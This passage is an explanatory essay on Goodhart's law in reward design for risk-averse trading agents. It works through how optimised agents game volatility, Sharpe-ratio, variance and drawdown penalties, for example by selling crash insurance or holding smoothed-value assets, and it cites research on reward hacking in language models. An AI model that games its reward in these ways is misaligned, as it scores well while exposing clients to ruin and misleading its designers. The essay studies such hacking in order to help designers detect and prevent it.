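# Goodhart's law in reward design for risk-sensitive agents: how penalties for drawdown, volatility and trading are gamed

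## Risk aversion, penalised rewards and Goodhart's law

Reinforcement learning trains software, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, acts, and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy to increase its expected total reward. For example, an agent might manage 100,000 dollars. Every morning it sees recent prices and its own holdings, and decides how to split the money between a stock index fund and cash. Every evening it receives the day's profit as its reward. After thousands of simulated days it has a policy, perhaps to hold more shares after calm weeks and fewer after rough ones.

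Most people who entrust their savings to an agent would give up some expected profit to avoid a large loss, and they want the agent to make this trade-off as they would. The designer's true objective is therefore good outcomes, as a risk-averse person values them. Training requires a formula, and the usual one is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the true objective. A policy games the proxy when it scores well on it in a way that does not serve the true objective.

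### Risk aversion and the certainty equivalent

Economists describe risk aversion with a utility function, which gives a value to each level of final wealth. For a risk-averse person, the function rises with wealth but is concave, so each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. An example is U(x) = 1 − 1/x, where x is final wealth as a multiple of starting wealth. Doubling the starting wealth adds 0.5 to utility, while halving it subtracts 1.

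Suppose a coin toss decides whether 100,000 dollars becomes 150,000 or 50,000. The average outcome is 100,000 dollars. The utilities of the two outcomes are 1/3 and −1, which average −1/3. A sure 75,000 dollars, or 0.75 times the starting wealth, has the same utility, so this person values it as much as the gamble. That sure amount is called the gamble's certainty equivalent. For a less cautious person whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, the certainty equivalent is about 86,600 dollars. Expected utility and the certainty equivalent always rank policies in the same order, so either can express the true objective.

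### From profit to a penalised reward

Rewarding an agent for profit alone leads to extreme bets. If a bet wins the stake with probability 0.6 and loses it with probability 0.4, each dollar staked gains 20 cents on average. The policy with the highest expected profit therefore stakes everything in every round. After ten rounds, expected wealth is 6.2 times the starting amount, but the agent has only a 0.6% chance of having anything left. An agent that can borrow would stake even more. A person whose utility from wealth x is 1 − 1/x would stake about a tenth of their wealth each round.

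The direct remedy is to pay the agent the utility of its final wealth. But then a year of trading, some 250 decisions, earns a single score at the end, and the agent needs a great many simulated years to work out which decisions earned it. Designers therefore tend to keep the daily profit and put the caution back as deductions:

reward = profit − λ₁ × volatility − λ₂ × drawdown − λ₃ × turnover

Volatility is the standard deviation of returns over a stated period. Drawdown is the fraction by which wealth is below its highest value so far. For example, an account that peaked at 120,000 dollars and now holds 90,000 is in a drawdown of 25%. Maximum drawdown is the largest such fraction over the whole period. Turnover is the value traded in a period as a fraction of the portfolio's value. Each λ is a penalty weight, the fixed amount of reward subtracted for each unit of the penalised quantity.

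These reward terms have sensible purposes. *Attention-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Portfolio Optimization* (2025) penalises variance (the square of volatility), and the weight on that penalty sets the strength of risk aversion. In *PPO-HRAP* (2026), the drawdown term discourages deepening losses, and the return term is meant to keep the policy from moving permanently into cash. *AlphaZeroBeta* (2026) penalises turnover because trading costs reduce returns and strategies that trade heavily are harder to run at scale.

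Penalised rewards vary in form. *HARLF* (2025) subtracts maximum drawdown and volatility from return, with weights between 0.5 and 2. *AlphaZeroBeta* divides excess return by recent volatility before subtracting a turnover penalty, so that part of the reward is similar to a rolling Sharpe ratio (average return above the risk-free rate, divided by volatility). *PPO-HRAP* ties the weight on drawdown to the VIX, an index of the US stock market volatility implied by option prices, so the penalty is lightest when markets are calm. Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, argue that any single measure invites gaming. They combine four measures in a weighted sum, though the agent still maximises that sum as a single number. They choose the weights by training agents on many combinations and comparing their results on historical data.

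The complaint about sparse feedback is also weaker than it looks. *Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards the agent at each step with the change in the utility of its wealth. Over an episode these changes add up to the utility of final wealth, so the agent gets frequent feedback and the designer keeps the original objective. The sum is exact only if later rewards count as much as early ones. The reward also subtracts a small penalty for Expected Shortfall, the average loss in a specified worst fraction of cases, so it no longer measures utility alone. The method also doesn't help a designer whose simulated market contains no crashes.

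### When an added term changes the best policy

The trick with utility works for a general reason. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) asked, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, which additions to a reward leave the optimal policy as it was. Their answer uses a potential, any function Φ that assigns a number to each state. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, the designer may add

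γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. The proof is mostly bookkeeping. When the additions pile up over a long run, each potential enters once with a plus and once with a minus, and only the starting one survives. That one is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies does not move.

The theorem also has a converse. Apart from rescaling the whole reward by a positive factor, any other kind of addition may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping (adding rewards to speed up learning) to such additions. In a typical bug, the designer rewards the agent for every step towards a goal but forgets to penalise steps away from it, so the agent walks in circles, earning reward on every lap.

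Penalties for drawdown and turnover are not differences of potentials. If wealth falls from 100,000 dollars to 90,000 and climbs back, differences of potentials sum to zero over the round trip when there is no discounting. A drawdown penalty, however, reduces the reward for every day below the peak, and a turnover penalty reduces it for every trade. *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* (2026) calls its daily penalty on squared drawdown "drawdown shaping", but the penalty is not neutral in the way that term implies. With the published coefficients, one day at 10% below the peak reduces the reward by as much as a profit of ten times the starting wealth would increase it.

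Designers want risk penalties to change the policy, because the profit-maximising policy is reckless. A penalty for every rise in drawdown, with a matching reward for every fall, would be a difference of potentials, and in an infinite-horizon discounted task it would not make the agent any more cautious. A risk penalty that changes the optimal policy therefore sets a new objective. Whether the new optimum is better than the old one depends on how well the penalised score tracks the true objective when an agent optimises that score.

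### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a paraphrase. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, attribute it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. But Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit the rewording to Keith Hoskin in 1996, and its popularity to Strathern a year later.

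*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the collapse, and each occurs in risk measurement.

- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so a high score is partly luck. The calmest of a thousand funds last year was probably less calm by nature than its record suggests.
- Extremal: the proxy followed the goal in the range where people observed it, and optimisation leaves that range. Among ordinary share portfolios, lower volatility goes with smaller losses, but the lowest volatility of all may belong to a crash seller, a strategy that earns a small steady gain and very rarely loses almost everything.
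- Causal: an action moves the measure and leaves the goal where it was. A property fund that reports a moving average of its valuations shows lower volatility and owns the same buildings.
- Adversarial: somebody with other aims exploits the measure. A trader with a limit on Value-at-Risk, the loss exceeded only with a stated small probability, here 1%, can sell insurance against an event with a probability of 0.9%, and the possible payout does not enter the figure.

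Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also the mildest kind, because a statistician can correct for it by adjusting high scores down towards the average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate, since behaviour changes sharply as optimisation grows stronger. For a trading agent, the extremal and causal kinds are the most worrying, because training searches policies that no human trader has run, while the designer's evidence that volatility or drawdown tracks risk comes from human-run portfolios.

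### Hackable proxies

Formal work on the question took shape in 2022, when Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a definition of a proxy that can go wrong. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect under one reward function, and J₂(π) for its total under another. The two functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

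J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

With J₁ as the proxy and J₂ as the true reward, some change of policy raises the first and lowers the second.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house of three rooms that matter equally. Rewarding it for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe, meaning that raising its score never makes the house worse overall. Rewarding it for the attic alone is hackable, because a robot that cleans only the attic outscores one that cleans both other rooms. The same problem arises in trading. Suppose a portfolio half in shares returns +11% or −5% with equal odds, for an average of 3% and a volatility of 8%. If the reward is the average return minus 0.5 times volatility, the portfolio scores 3 − 0.5 × 8 = −1, while cash, with no return and no volatility, scores 0. Yet a client with utility 1 − 1/x values the portfolio as much as a sure gain of about 2.4%, so moving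 to cash raises the score but makes the client worse off.

Skalse and colleagues proved that hackable pairs of reward functions are nearly unavoidable. Suppose the set of policies contains an open set, roughly a policy together with every slight random variation on it. Then any two reward functions that form an unhackable pair, and that each rank some policies above others, must rank all the policies identically. The proof uses the fact that total reward is linear in a policy's visit counts, the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. If two linear functions point in different directions, some change in the visit counts raises one and lowers the other. So a penalised reward over the full range of policies either ranks them exactly as the true objective does, ranks them all equally, or is hackable.

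Finite sets of policies are less restrictive, and the 2022 paper concluded that safe, non-equivalent proxies always exist for them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for this result, requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always lie on one line, and any proxy that prefers one of the two either agrees with the true reward or reverses it.

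Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is strict. It counts even trivial reversals and ones that training would never encounter, so a hackable proxy may well go unhacked. Their results also cover only finite environments and rewards that depend on the current state and action, so a drawdown penalty fits the theory only if the state includes the running peak. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition that is easier for a reviewer to use. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations that some base policy visits, and an optimised policy is hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy. For a trading agent, the base policy could be the index fund that the client would otherwise hold.

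### How much optimisation is too much

A hackable proxy can still be useful for a while. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how long in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random transition tables, where they knew the true reward. For each environment, they blended the true reward with a random one in varying proportions to make ten proxies at increasing distances from the truth. They then optimised each proxy harder and harder. Goodhart's law appeared in 19.3% of the experiments, where the true reward first rose and then fell.

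Their geometric explanation represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. The possible points fill a convex solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's total reward is how far its point lies along that direction. Training on the proxy moves the point in the proxy's direction. If the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, this raises both while the point is inside the solid. When the point hits a face, it has to slide along it, following the component of the proxy's direction that lies in the face, which may lead away from the true reward. Each new face bends the path further from the proxy's direction, so the risk of lowering the true reward grows as training continues.

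The same picture gives a rule for when to stop training. If the designer is confident that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, they can be equally confident that a step at an angle of at most 90° − θ to the proxy will not lower the true reward. The larger a step's angle to the proxy, the more slowly the proxy rises along it. Training should therefore stop before the first step on which the proxy's gain, per unit of distance in visit counts, falls below sin θ times its steepest possible slope. For θ = 30°, that is half the steepest slope.

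In the experiments of Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented the drop every time, but stopping early gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The rule also requires visit counts, which are hard to compute in large environments, and θ, which here is the angle between a penalised trading reward and a client's utility. Nobody has a good way to specify that angle, and if the guess is too small, the guarantee no longer holds.

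Later theoretical papers are more pessimistic on this point. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI cannot locate the breaking point in advance and should limit optimisation on principle. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, set out conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, outcome-based proxy leads to catastrophe, even though random behaviour would have been harmless. In their model, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives valuable results, but the designer would again have to know that amount. The pattern is the same rise and fall as in the 2023 experiments, on a larger scale.

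### What heavy-tailed errors add

The angle between two rewards can be the same whether the proxy is slightly wrong everywhere or enormously wrong in a few places. Since 2024 several theorists have studied that difference. They write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ the error, and study the error's tail, which is how quickly the probability of extreme values falls. It falls quickly in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, and slowly in a heavy-tailed one, such as a power law.

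El-Mhamdi and Hoang study how narrowly one can select on a proxy before it stops being informative among the top scorers, assuming its error is independent of the goal. If the overall correlation between proxy and goal is 0.99 and errors are normal, their formula allows selection down to roughly the best one in fifty billion. If errors instead follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, selecting more narrowly than the top 14% can be counterproductive at the same correlation, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. A backtest that shows excellent agreement between a risk penalty and real losses therefore gives little assurance if training then picks one policy out of millions.

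Keeping the agent close to a trusted starting policy does not necessarily help. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied language models that learn from human ratings under a penalty on KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. When errors in the proxy reward are light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the optimal policy reach high true utility. When the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward but are no better than the model they started from. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL with Rényi divergence, which penalises large shifts in probability more heavily. They prove that a fixed limit on this divergence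 keeps the proxy reward bounded for a broad family of heavy tails, a weaker result than showing that the true reward increases.

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption that error and goal are independent. If both are normal and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising as the proxy does, even though the correlation among top scorers fades to nothing. They call this case benign. They then build a heavy-tailed case in which large errors tend to accompany poor values of the goal, and there pushing the proxy up drives the expected goal down to its minimum. Surprisingly, it gets there faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter. (They call this outcome "strong" Goodhart, a term that El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used for a negative correlation.)

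They also suggest that combining several proxies might reduce the problem, which is the hope behind composite rewards like that of Srivastava and colleagues. Combining proxies helps to the extent that their errors differ. If volatility, drawdown and the Sharpe ratio are all computed from the same price history, and that history contains no crash, none of them reflects the risk of one.

None of this work measured the errors of a trading reward, so applying the theory to risk penalties is an inference, though a small one. A penalty computed from returns that include no crash is most wrong about the policies that a crash would ruin. The error is then large for policies whose true value is poor, as in Majka and El-Mhamdi's bad case, and training on the penalised reward favours those policies.

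## Penalising volatility, and how a policy lowers it without lowering risk

A penalty on variance has better foundations than the other usual deductions, because it follows from expected utility when gains and losses are small. Suppose a person starts with wealth 1 and takes a gamble with return r, ending with 1 + r. If r is small, then

U(1 + r) ≈ U(1) + U′(1) × r + ½ U″(1) × r²

Write the certainty equivalent as a sure return c, whose utility is about U(1) + U′(1) × c. Averaging the first line over all outcomes, setting the result equal to the utility of c and dividing by U′(1) gives

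c ≈ mean of r − (a/2) × variance of r, where a = −U″(1)/U′(1)

This treats the average of r² as the variance, ignoring the square of the mean, which is tiny over a day or a month. Economists call *a* the coefficient of relative risk aversion. It equals 1 for logarithmic utility and 2 for the utility 1 − 1/x. The right penalty weight on variance is therefore half the client's coefficient.

The approximation can be accurate even for fairly large bets. For the earlier coin toss between 150,000 and 50,000 dollars, it gives the exact certainty equivalent at risk aversion 2 and is only about 900 dollars too high at risk aversion 1. With normally distributed returns and an exponential utility function, the formula is exact for bets of any size. In other cases, it is reliable only if every outcome that matters to the client is fairly small, which a low variance does not guarantee.

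### What the agent does with the penalty

Suppose a share fund earns 6.4% a year more than cash, with a volatility of 16%. An agent that puts a fraction x of its wealth in the fund scores 0.064x − λ × 0.0256x², where λ is the penalty weight. With λ = 2, which suits a client with risk aversion 4, the agent scores highest by holding 62.5% in shares. For a less cautious client, λ is lower and the agent holds more shares.

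Many designers deduct volatility instead of variance. The score then rises or falls in a straight line with the size of the position, because doubling a position doubles both its expected profit and its volatility. The agent therefore borrows as much as the rules allow if the fund's Sharpe ratio is above the penalty weight, and stays in cash if it is below. The Sharpe ratio also depends on the period: this fund's is 0.4 over a year but only about 0.025 over a day. A sensible-looking weight of 0.1 on daily volatility produces an agent that never buys shares, while the same weight on yearly volatility produces one that borrows to the limit.

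With a quadratic penalty and a well-behaved market, reinforcement learning finds roughly the right policy. *Deep Deterministic Portfolio Optimization* (Chaouki, Hardiman and colleagues, 2020) tested agents in artificial markets where the best strategy was known, at least approximately. In one, the reward was profit minus trading costs minus λ times the squared position. The best position without trading costs is the predicted return divided by 2λ, and with costs the best strategy moves towards that position gradually, earning 0.681 per step. Sixteen trained agents averaged 0.665 when their rewards contained no random noise. When the unpredictable part of returns was ten times as large as the predictable part, the average fell to 0.596 and the worst agent earned 0.415.

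In that market, the agents could take more risk only by holding a larger position, so they could not game the penalty. Chaouki and colleagues also noticed that profits approached their best level sooner than rewards did, which suggests that the agents learned to follow the signal and control costs before they fine-tuned their risk. Early stopping, which Karwowski and colleagues proposed as a remedy for Goodhart's law, may therefore halt a trading agent before it has learned to limit its risk.

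A designer also has to choose what to measure. The common options are:

- the variance of total return, which compares the final results of many whole episodes;
- the variance of per-step reward, which compares individual days or months with their average;
- downside deviation, which squares only the losses, averages them over all periods and takes the square root;
- the differential Sharpe ratio, which rewards each return according to how much it moves a running Sharpe ratio.

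### The crash seller

In a hypothetical example, strategy A holds ordinary assets, and its monthly returns are normally distributed with a mean of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 3%. Strategy B gains 0.7% in almost every month, but each month it has a 0.1% chance of losing 90% of its wealth. An agent could build something close to B by selling insurance against market crashes, as some real funds have done.

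B's mean return is 0.999 × 0.7% − 0.001 × 90%, or 0.61% a month. Its two outcomes are 90.7 percentage points apart, so its standard deviation is 90.7% × √(0.001 × 0.999), or 2.87%. B therefore has both the higher mean and the lower volatility, and no penalty weight, however large, makes A score better. The table compares the scores with the exact certainty equivalents, all per month. (For A these ignore losses above 100%, which are more than 33 standard deviations away.)

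| Client's risk aversion | Weight on variance | Score of A | Score of B | Certainty equivalent of A | Certainty equivalent of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.455% | 0.568% | 0.455% | 0.468% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.410% | 0.527% | 0.410% | −0.205% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.320% | 0.445% | 0.320% | −20.3% |

For a client with logarithmic utility, B is slightly better, so selling crash insurance isn't always a mistake. At a risk aversion of 2, B is worse than cash. At 4, the client would rather take a sure loss of 20% than hold B for a month, yet B's penalised score is still well ahead.

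The approximation fails because of a single outcome, the crash. At risk aversion 4, utility depends on 1/x³, which is 1,000 for a client left with a tenth of their wealth. The expansion behind the variance penalty stops at the squared term and gives only 8.56. It misses more than 99% of the harm, an error too large for the crash's low probability to offset.

Making the crash worse lowers the agent's score only slightly. If B lost everything instead of 90%, its score at a weight of 2 would fall from 0.445% to 0.397%, which is still above A's. Without borrowing, an agent can't lose more than its whole wealth, so a disaster with probability p adds at most about λp to the penalty. The client's loss of utility has no such limit. A client with a risk aversion of 1 or more would refuse any chance of total ruin, whatever the profit in other months.

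The analysis so far assumes that the designer knows the true odds. In practice the agent learns from a sample, and 94% of five-year windows contain no crash. In such a window B gains 0.7% every month with no volatility, so it scores 0.7% at any penalty weight. In a window with one crash, B loses an average of 0.8% a month, and the agent learns to avoid B. Longer histories or simulated crashes can correct this sampling error, but they don't fix the variance penalty, because the scores in the table would be the same with unlimited data.

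Downside deviation is a somewhat better penalty than volatility. Srivastava and colleagues use it in their composite reward, reasoning that investors mind losses but not gains. A's downside deviation is 1.85% a month and B's is 2.85%, so a high enough weight on the penalty favours A. But if the probability of the crash falls from 0.1% to 0.04%, B's downside deviation drops to 1.80%. B then again has the higher mean and the lower measured risk, even though its certainty equivalent at risk aversion 4 is still a loss of about 10% a month. In a window without a crash, B's downside deviation and volatility are both zero.

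### The differential Sharpe ratio

Dividing by volatility removes the need for a penalty weight, but an agent usually needs a reward at every step, and a Sharpe ratio describes a whole series of returns. In 1998 Moody and Saffell, in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, used a way round this. They keep a running average A of returns and another, B, of squared returns, both giving more weight to recent periods. When a new return R arrives, the reward is the rate at which the running Sharpe ratio changes as the averages begin to take R into account:

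reward = [B × (R − A) − ½A × (R² − B)] / (B − A²)^1.5

Moody and Saffell trained a system on monthly US data to switch between the S&P 500 index and Treasury bills. They retrained it every year on the previous 20 years and charged it 0.5% for trading. Over the 25 test years from 1970 to 1994, a majority vote of the trained systems had a Sharpe ratio of 0.83, against 0.34 for holding the index. It also bet against the index during the 1987 crash. The result is impressive but provides little evidence about gaming, because the system could only buy the index, bet against it or stay out, with a fixed position size, and so had no way to sell insurance against crashes.

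An agent with more freedom could exploit the formula. When average returns are positive, the reward rises with the return R only up to R = B/A, and then falls. With an average return of 0.5% a month and a standard deviation of 3%, the reward peaks at a monthly return of 18.5%. A gain of 37% in a month earns the same reward as no gain, and a larger gain earns less.

The denominator is a bigger worry because the agent controls it. If a crash seller's returns in ordinary months vary by only 0.1% around a mean of 0.7%, its running monthly Sharpe ratio is 7, far above what strategies without hidden risk achieve. If no crash occurs during training, the agent never sees the risk. If one does, the small denominator makes the penalty nearly three million times the reward for an ordinary good month, and one update of that size can wreck the policy instead of teaching it to avoid the risk.

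Other ratios share this weakness. The composite reward of Srivastava and colleagues includes the Treynor ratio, which divides excess return by beta, the portfolio's sensitivity to the market. Because the agent chooses the portfolio, it can push beta below the normal range of 0.3 to 3, which they rely on to argue that this term stays bounded. A strategy whose gains barely move with the market, such as a crash seller's in calm months, has a beta close to zero and a nearly unlimited score.

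### Gains that lower the score

A variance penalty also penalises unexpected gains. Suppose an agent holds 100,000 dollars in cash and is offered a free lottery ticket with a 1% chance of paying another 100,000 dollars. The ticket can't lose money, so any client would take it. It adds 1% to the expected return and 0.0099 to the variance. At a penalty weight of 2, accepting it would lower the score from 0 to −0.98%, so the agent turns it down. If the agent could choose the size of the prize, it would choose about 25,000 dollars.

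Differentiating the score shows that, in general, adding a little money to one possible outcome raises the score only if that outcome is less than 1/(2λ) above the average return. With a penalty weight λ of 2, the limit is 25 percentage points. A share fund rarely beats its average by that much in a month, but it often does over five years. The problem therefore matters most to designers who penalise the variance of total return over a long horizon.

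The best policy under such a penalty raises its stakes after losses, although the penalty was supposed to produce caution. Cui, Li and Shi derive this policy in *Better Than Pre-committed Optimal Mean-Variance Policy in a Jump Diffusion Market*, for an investor who fixes a plan on the first day and follows it. The amount held in shares is proportional to the gap between current wealth and a target. For the share fund above, with a five-year horizon, a penalty weight of 2 and cash that earns nothing, their formula gives a target of 155,600 dollars for an account that starts with 100,000. The policy begins by borrowing 39,000 dollars to hold 139,000 in shares. If wealth falls to 50,000, it holds 264,000 in shares, more than five times the remaining wealth. If wealth rises to 140,000, it holds only 39,000.

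When wealth is above the target, the policy tries to lose some of it, because the excess is penalised as a deviation. At 180,000 dollars, it bets 61,000 against the fund, even though the fund is expected to rise. Wealth never passes the target if prices move continuously and the investor can trade at every instant, but a sudden jump in prices can carry it past. In this example, a rise of more than 40% in the fund would be enough. An agent that trades only occasionally faces the same problem if prices rise that much between two trades.

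*Better than dynamic mean-variance* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2012) studies an investor who trades at fixed dates and may take money out of the portfolio. Whenever total wealth has passed the threshold, the revised policy withdraws some of it instead of betting to lose it. The money that stays invested reaches the same mean and variance as under the original plan, and the investor also has the withdrawn cash. Cui and colleagues extended the result to markets with jumps, and *Better Than Optimal Mean–variance Portfolio Policy in Multi-Period Asset–liability Management Problem* (Cui, Li and Yang) extended it to investors who also have debts to meet.

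A human investor benefits from this because they can spend the withdrawn cash, but the score improves only because it excludes that cash. A trading agent usually cannot withdraw money, but it can get rid of it by trading back and forth and paying the trading costs. A reviewer who sees an agent trade heavily or bet against its own forecasts after a large gain should check whether the reward includes the variance of total return.

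### Per-step variance and total variance

Penalising volatility at each step avoids the target, and is the better choice for many trading agents. If daily returns are independent and the client has constant relative risk aversion, the policy that is best for the final outcome is also best for each day. A penalty on daily variance then approximates what the client wants, apart from crashes. If returns are related over time, the approximation can be badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss on 1 January decides whether an account gains or loses 0.02% on every trading day of the year. Its daily standard deviation is 0.02%, which would imply a yearly standard deviation of about 0.3% if the days were independent, but the true figure is 5%. An agent could exploit this difference by choosing assets whose losses show up slowly, such as property with smoothed valuations.

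Per-step variance can also be high when there is no risk. *An Alternative to Variance* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a maze in which each move costs 1 point and reaching the goal earns a bonus. A safe path takes ten moves and then collects the bonus, with no randomness, so its total return has zero variance whatever the bonus. The variance of its per-step rewards is 10 if the bonus is 10 and about 36 if the bonus is 20, because the last reward differs from the others. Per-step variance gives only a loose upper bound on total variance. With a discount factor of 0.999, the bound is a million times the per-step variance, while the total variance for independent rewards is only about 500 times the per-step variance.

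In the maze, this error stopped an agent from doing its task. Luo and colleagues tested an earlier method that replaces each reward r with r − λr² + 2λry, where y is the policy's average reward per step. At the start of training, y is slightly negative. With λ = 0.2, a bonus of 20 for reaching the goal becomes a penalty of 60.7. Walking to the goal then earns a total of about −70, which is still better than the roughly −100 for wandering until time runs out. Doubling the bonus to 40 changes the modified reward for reaching the goal to −281.5, so the best policy is never to arrive, and the agent learned to avoid the goal.

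Ordinary daily returns are too small for this to happen if they are written as fractions. With a weight of 2, a gain of 1% then earns a reward of 0.01 − 2 × 0.01² = 0.0098, so the penalty barely reduces it. If the code instead records the same gain as 1 (for 1%), the reward is 1 − 2 × 1² = −1, and the agent learns to avoid such gains.

Total variance is sensitive to units for the same reason. Multiplying all rewards by 100 multiplies the mean by 100 and the variance by 10,000, so the penalty becomes 100 times as large relative to profit. Total variance is also hard to learn from, because each update depends on squared returns, which makes the estimates noisy, and an unbiased estimate needs two separate sets of episodes. Finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it efficiently for every problem.

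### Gini deviation

Luo and colleagues proposed replacing variance with Gini deviation. Draw two returns independently from the same policy and call them X₁ and X₂. Then

variance = ½ × average of (X₁ − X₂)²

Gini deviation = ½ × average of |X₁ − X₂|

Without the square, large returns no longer dominate the updates. Multiplying all rewards by 100 also multiplies the penalty by 100, so the designer can change units without changing the objective.

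They compared an agent trained on this penalty with four variance-based methods, running each ten times. In the maze, the shortest path to the goal crossed a square that gave a random reward of −15, −1 or 13, and a slightly longer path avoided it. When the goal was worth 20, the basic total-variance method and the per-step method both found the safe path. When it was worth 40, the per-step method failed and all three total-variance methods did worse, although the larger goal reward adds nothing to the safe path's variance. The Gini agent learned the safe path in both cases.

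The difference was larger in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft earns 100 points for landing. The experimenters added random noise, with a standard deviation of 90 points, to landings on the right-hand side. None of the four variance-based agents learned to land properly. The Gini agent earned about as much as an agent with no risk penalty and landed on the left more often.

The results with simulated robots were more mixed. Where noise affected only one region, the per-step method also learned to avoid that region. Where noise faded as the robot moved forward, so that it had to cross a risky stretch to reach safety, only the Gini agent clearly moved forward. The Gini method needs a batch of complete episodes for each update, 10 to 50 in these experiments, so it learns less from each episode than methods that update at every step.

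A follow-up, *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025), corrected a bias in the 2023 method's estimates and compared nine measures of spread as penalties. It tested them in a similar maze with four kinds of noise, in Lunar Lander and on two simulated robots. Penalising variance or its downside version made updates unstable, and the agent often failed to learn a reasonable policy. Taking the square root helped, making the downside version reliable in most tests, but ordinary standard deviation still did poorly when the noise was far from normal. The most consistent measures were Gini deviation and the gap between the mean return and the Expected Shortfall (here, the average of the worst 20% of returns).

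One agent in the 2025 experiments was penalised using the inter-quantile range, here the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles. It learned more slowly when extreme rewards fell outside those percentiles, because they barely affected the penalty. An agent that can choose its own distribution could therefore move all its risk outside that range, including into rare losses, without increasing the penalty much.

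Neither paper tests for that kind of gaming. In their environments, the risky option is the safe one with noise added, so almost any measure of spread identifies it correctly. The experiments therefore show which penalties an agent can learn from. The crash seller's standard deviation is 2.87% a month, against 3% for strategy A. Its Gini deviation is 0.09%, against 1.69%, which makes it look almost nineteen times safer. (Both papers state that variance is at least √3 times Gini deviation. The inequality holds for standard deviation instead, and the crash seller is a counterexample to the printed version.) The gap between the mean and the average of the worst 20% of months also makes the crash seller look much safer, at 0.36% against 4.20%.

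Variance squares each return's deviation from the mean, which makes it hard to learn from but gives extra weight to rare, large losses. Gini deviation avoids the squaring and so removes both effects. A designer who adopts it for stable training therefore gives the agent a stronger incentive to sell insurance against crashes than a variance penalty would.

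## Penalising drawdown, and what the agent does at and below its peak

Drawdown depends on the order of returns because it measures how far the account has fallen from its earlier peak. Volatility depends on the size of returns but not their order, so ten losing days produce the same figure whether they come in a row or are scattered through the year. The penalties below all use d, the current fall as a fraction of the peak, although *On Control of Drawdown* (2026) also mentions measuring the fall as an amount of money.

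### Four penalties with one name

Designers turn this quantity into a penalty in at least four ways:

- a level penalty subtracts λ × d at every step;
- a squared penalty subtracts λ × d² at every step;
- an increase penalty subtracts λ times each rise in d, and nothing when d falls or stays the same;
- a maximum penalty subtracts λ times the largest d of the episode.

The penalties can differ on which of two accounts did worse. Both accounts below start at 100,000 dollars, and the table shows the total that each penalty would multiply by λ.

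| Value after each of four days (thousands) | Sum of d | Sum of d² | Sum of increases | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 95, 85, 100 | 30% | 0.035 | 20% | 15% |
| 85, 85, 85, 85 | 60% | 0.090 | 15% | 15% |

The penalty on increases in drawdown is higher for the account that recovered fully than for the one that never did. Every loss increases the drawdown, whether the account is at or below its peak, so this penalises every losing day, and the peak only sets the scale of the penalty.

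*PPO-HRAP* uses this form so that the agent is penalised for new losses but not repeatedly for old ones. The penalty's weight is 0.05 when the VIX is at its average for the past year. It rises to 0.125 when the VIX is three standard deviations above that average, and falls to zero when it is two below. These small weights matter because the reward for holding shares for a day is also small. For the share fund in the previous section, with a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.025, gains add up to only about 1.065 times losses. An agent with no other penalty would therefore buy as much of the fund as it could at a weight of 0.05, and none at a weight of 0.07. *PPO-HRAP* makes this change less abrupt by taking 60% of each position from a fixed rule based on trend and volatility. Its maximum drawdown in 2020–2022 was 18.5%, against 34.1% for holding the index, but the fixed rule may account for much of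 the difference.

*Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) squares each increase in drawdown before subtracting it. A one-day fall of 10% of the peak adds 0.01 to the penalised total, while ten daily falls of 1% of the peak add 0.001 altogether. Because the penalty is a tenth as large when the same loss is spread over ten days, it too favours assets with smoothed valuations.

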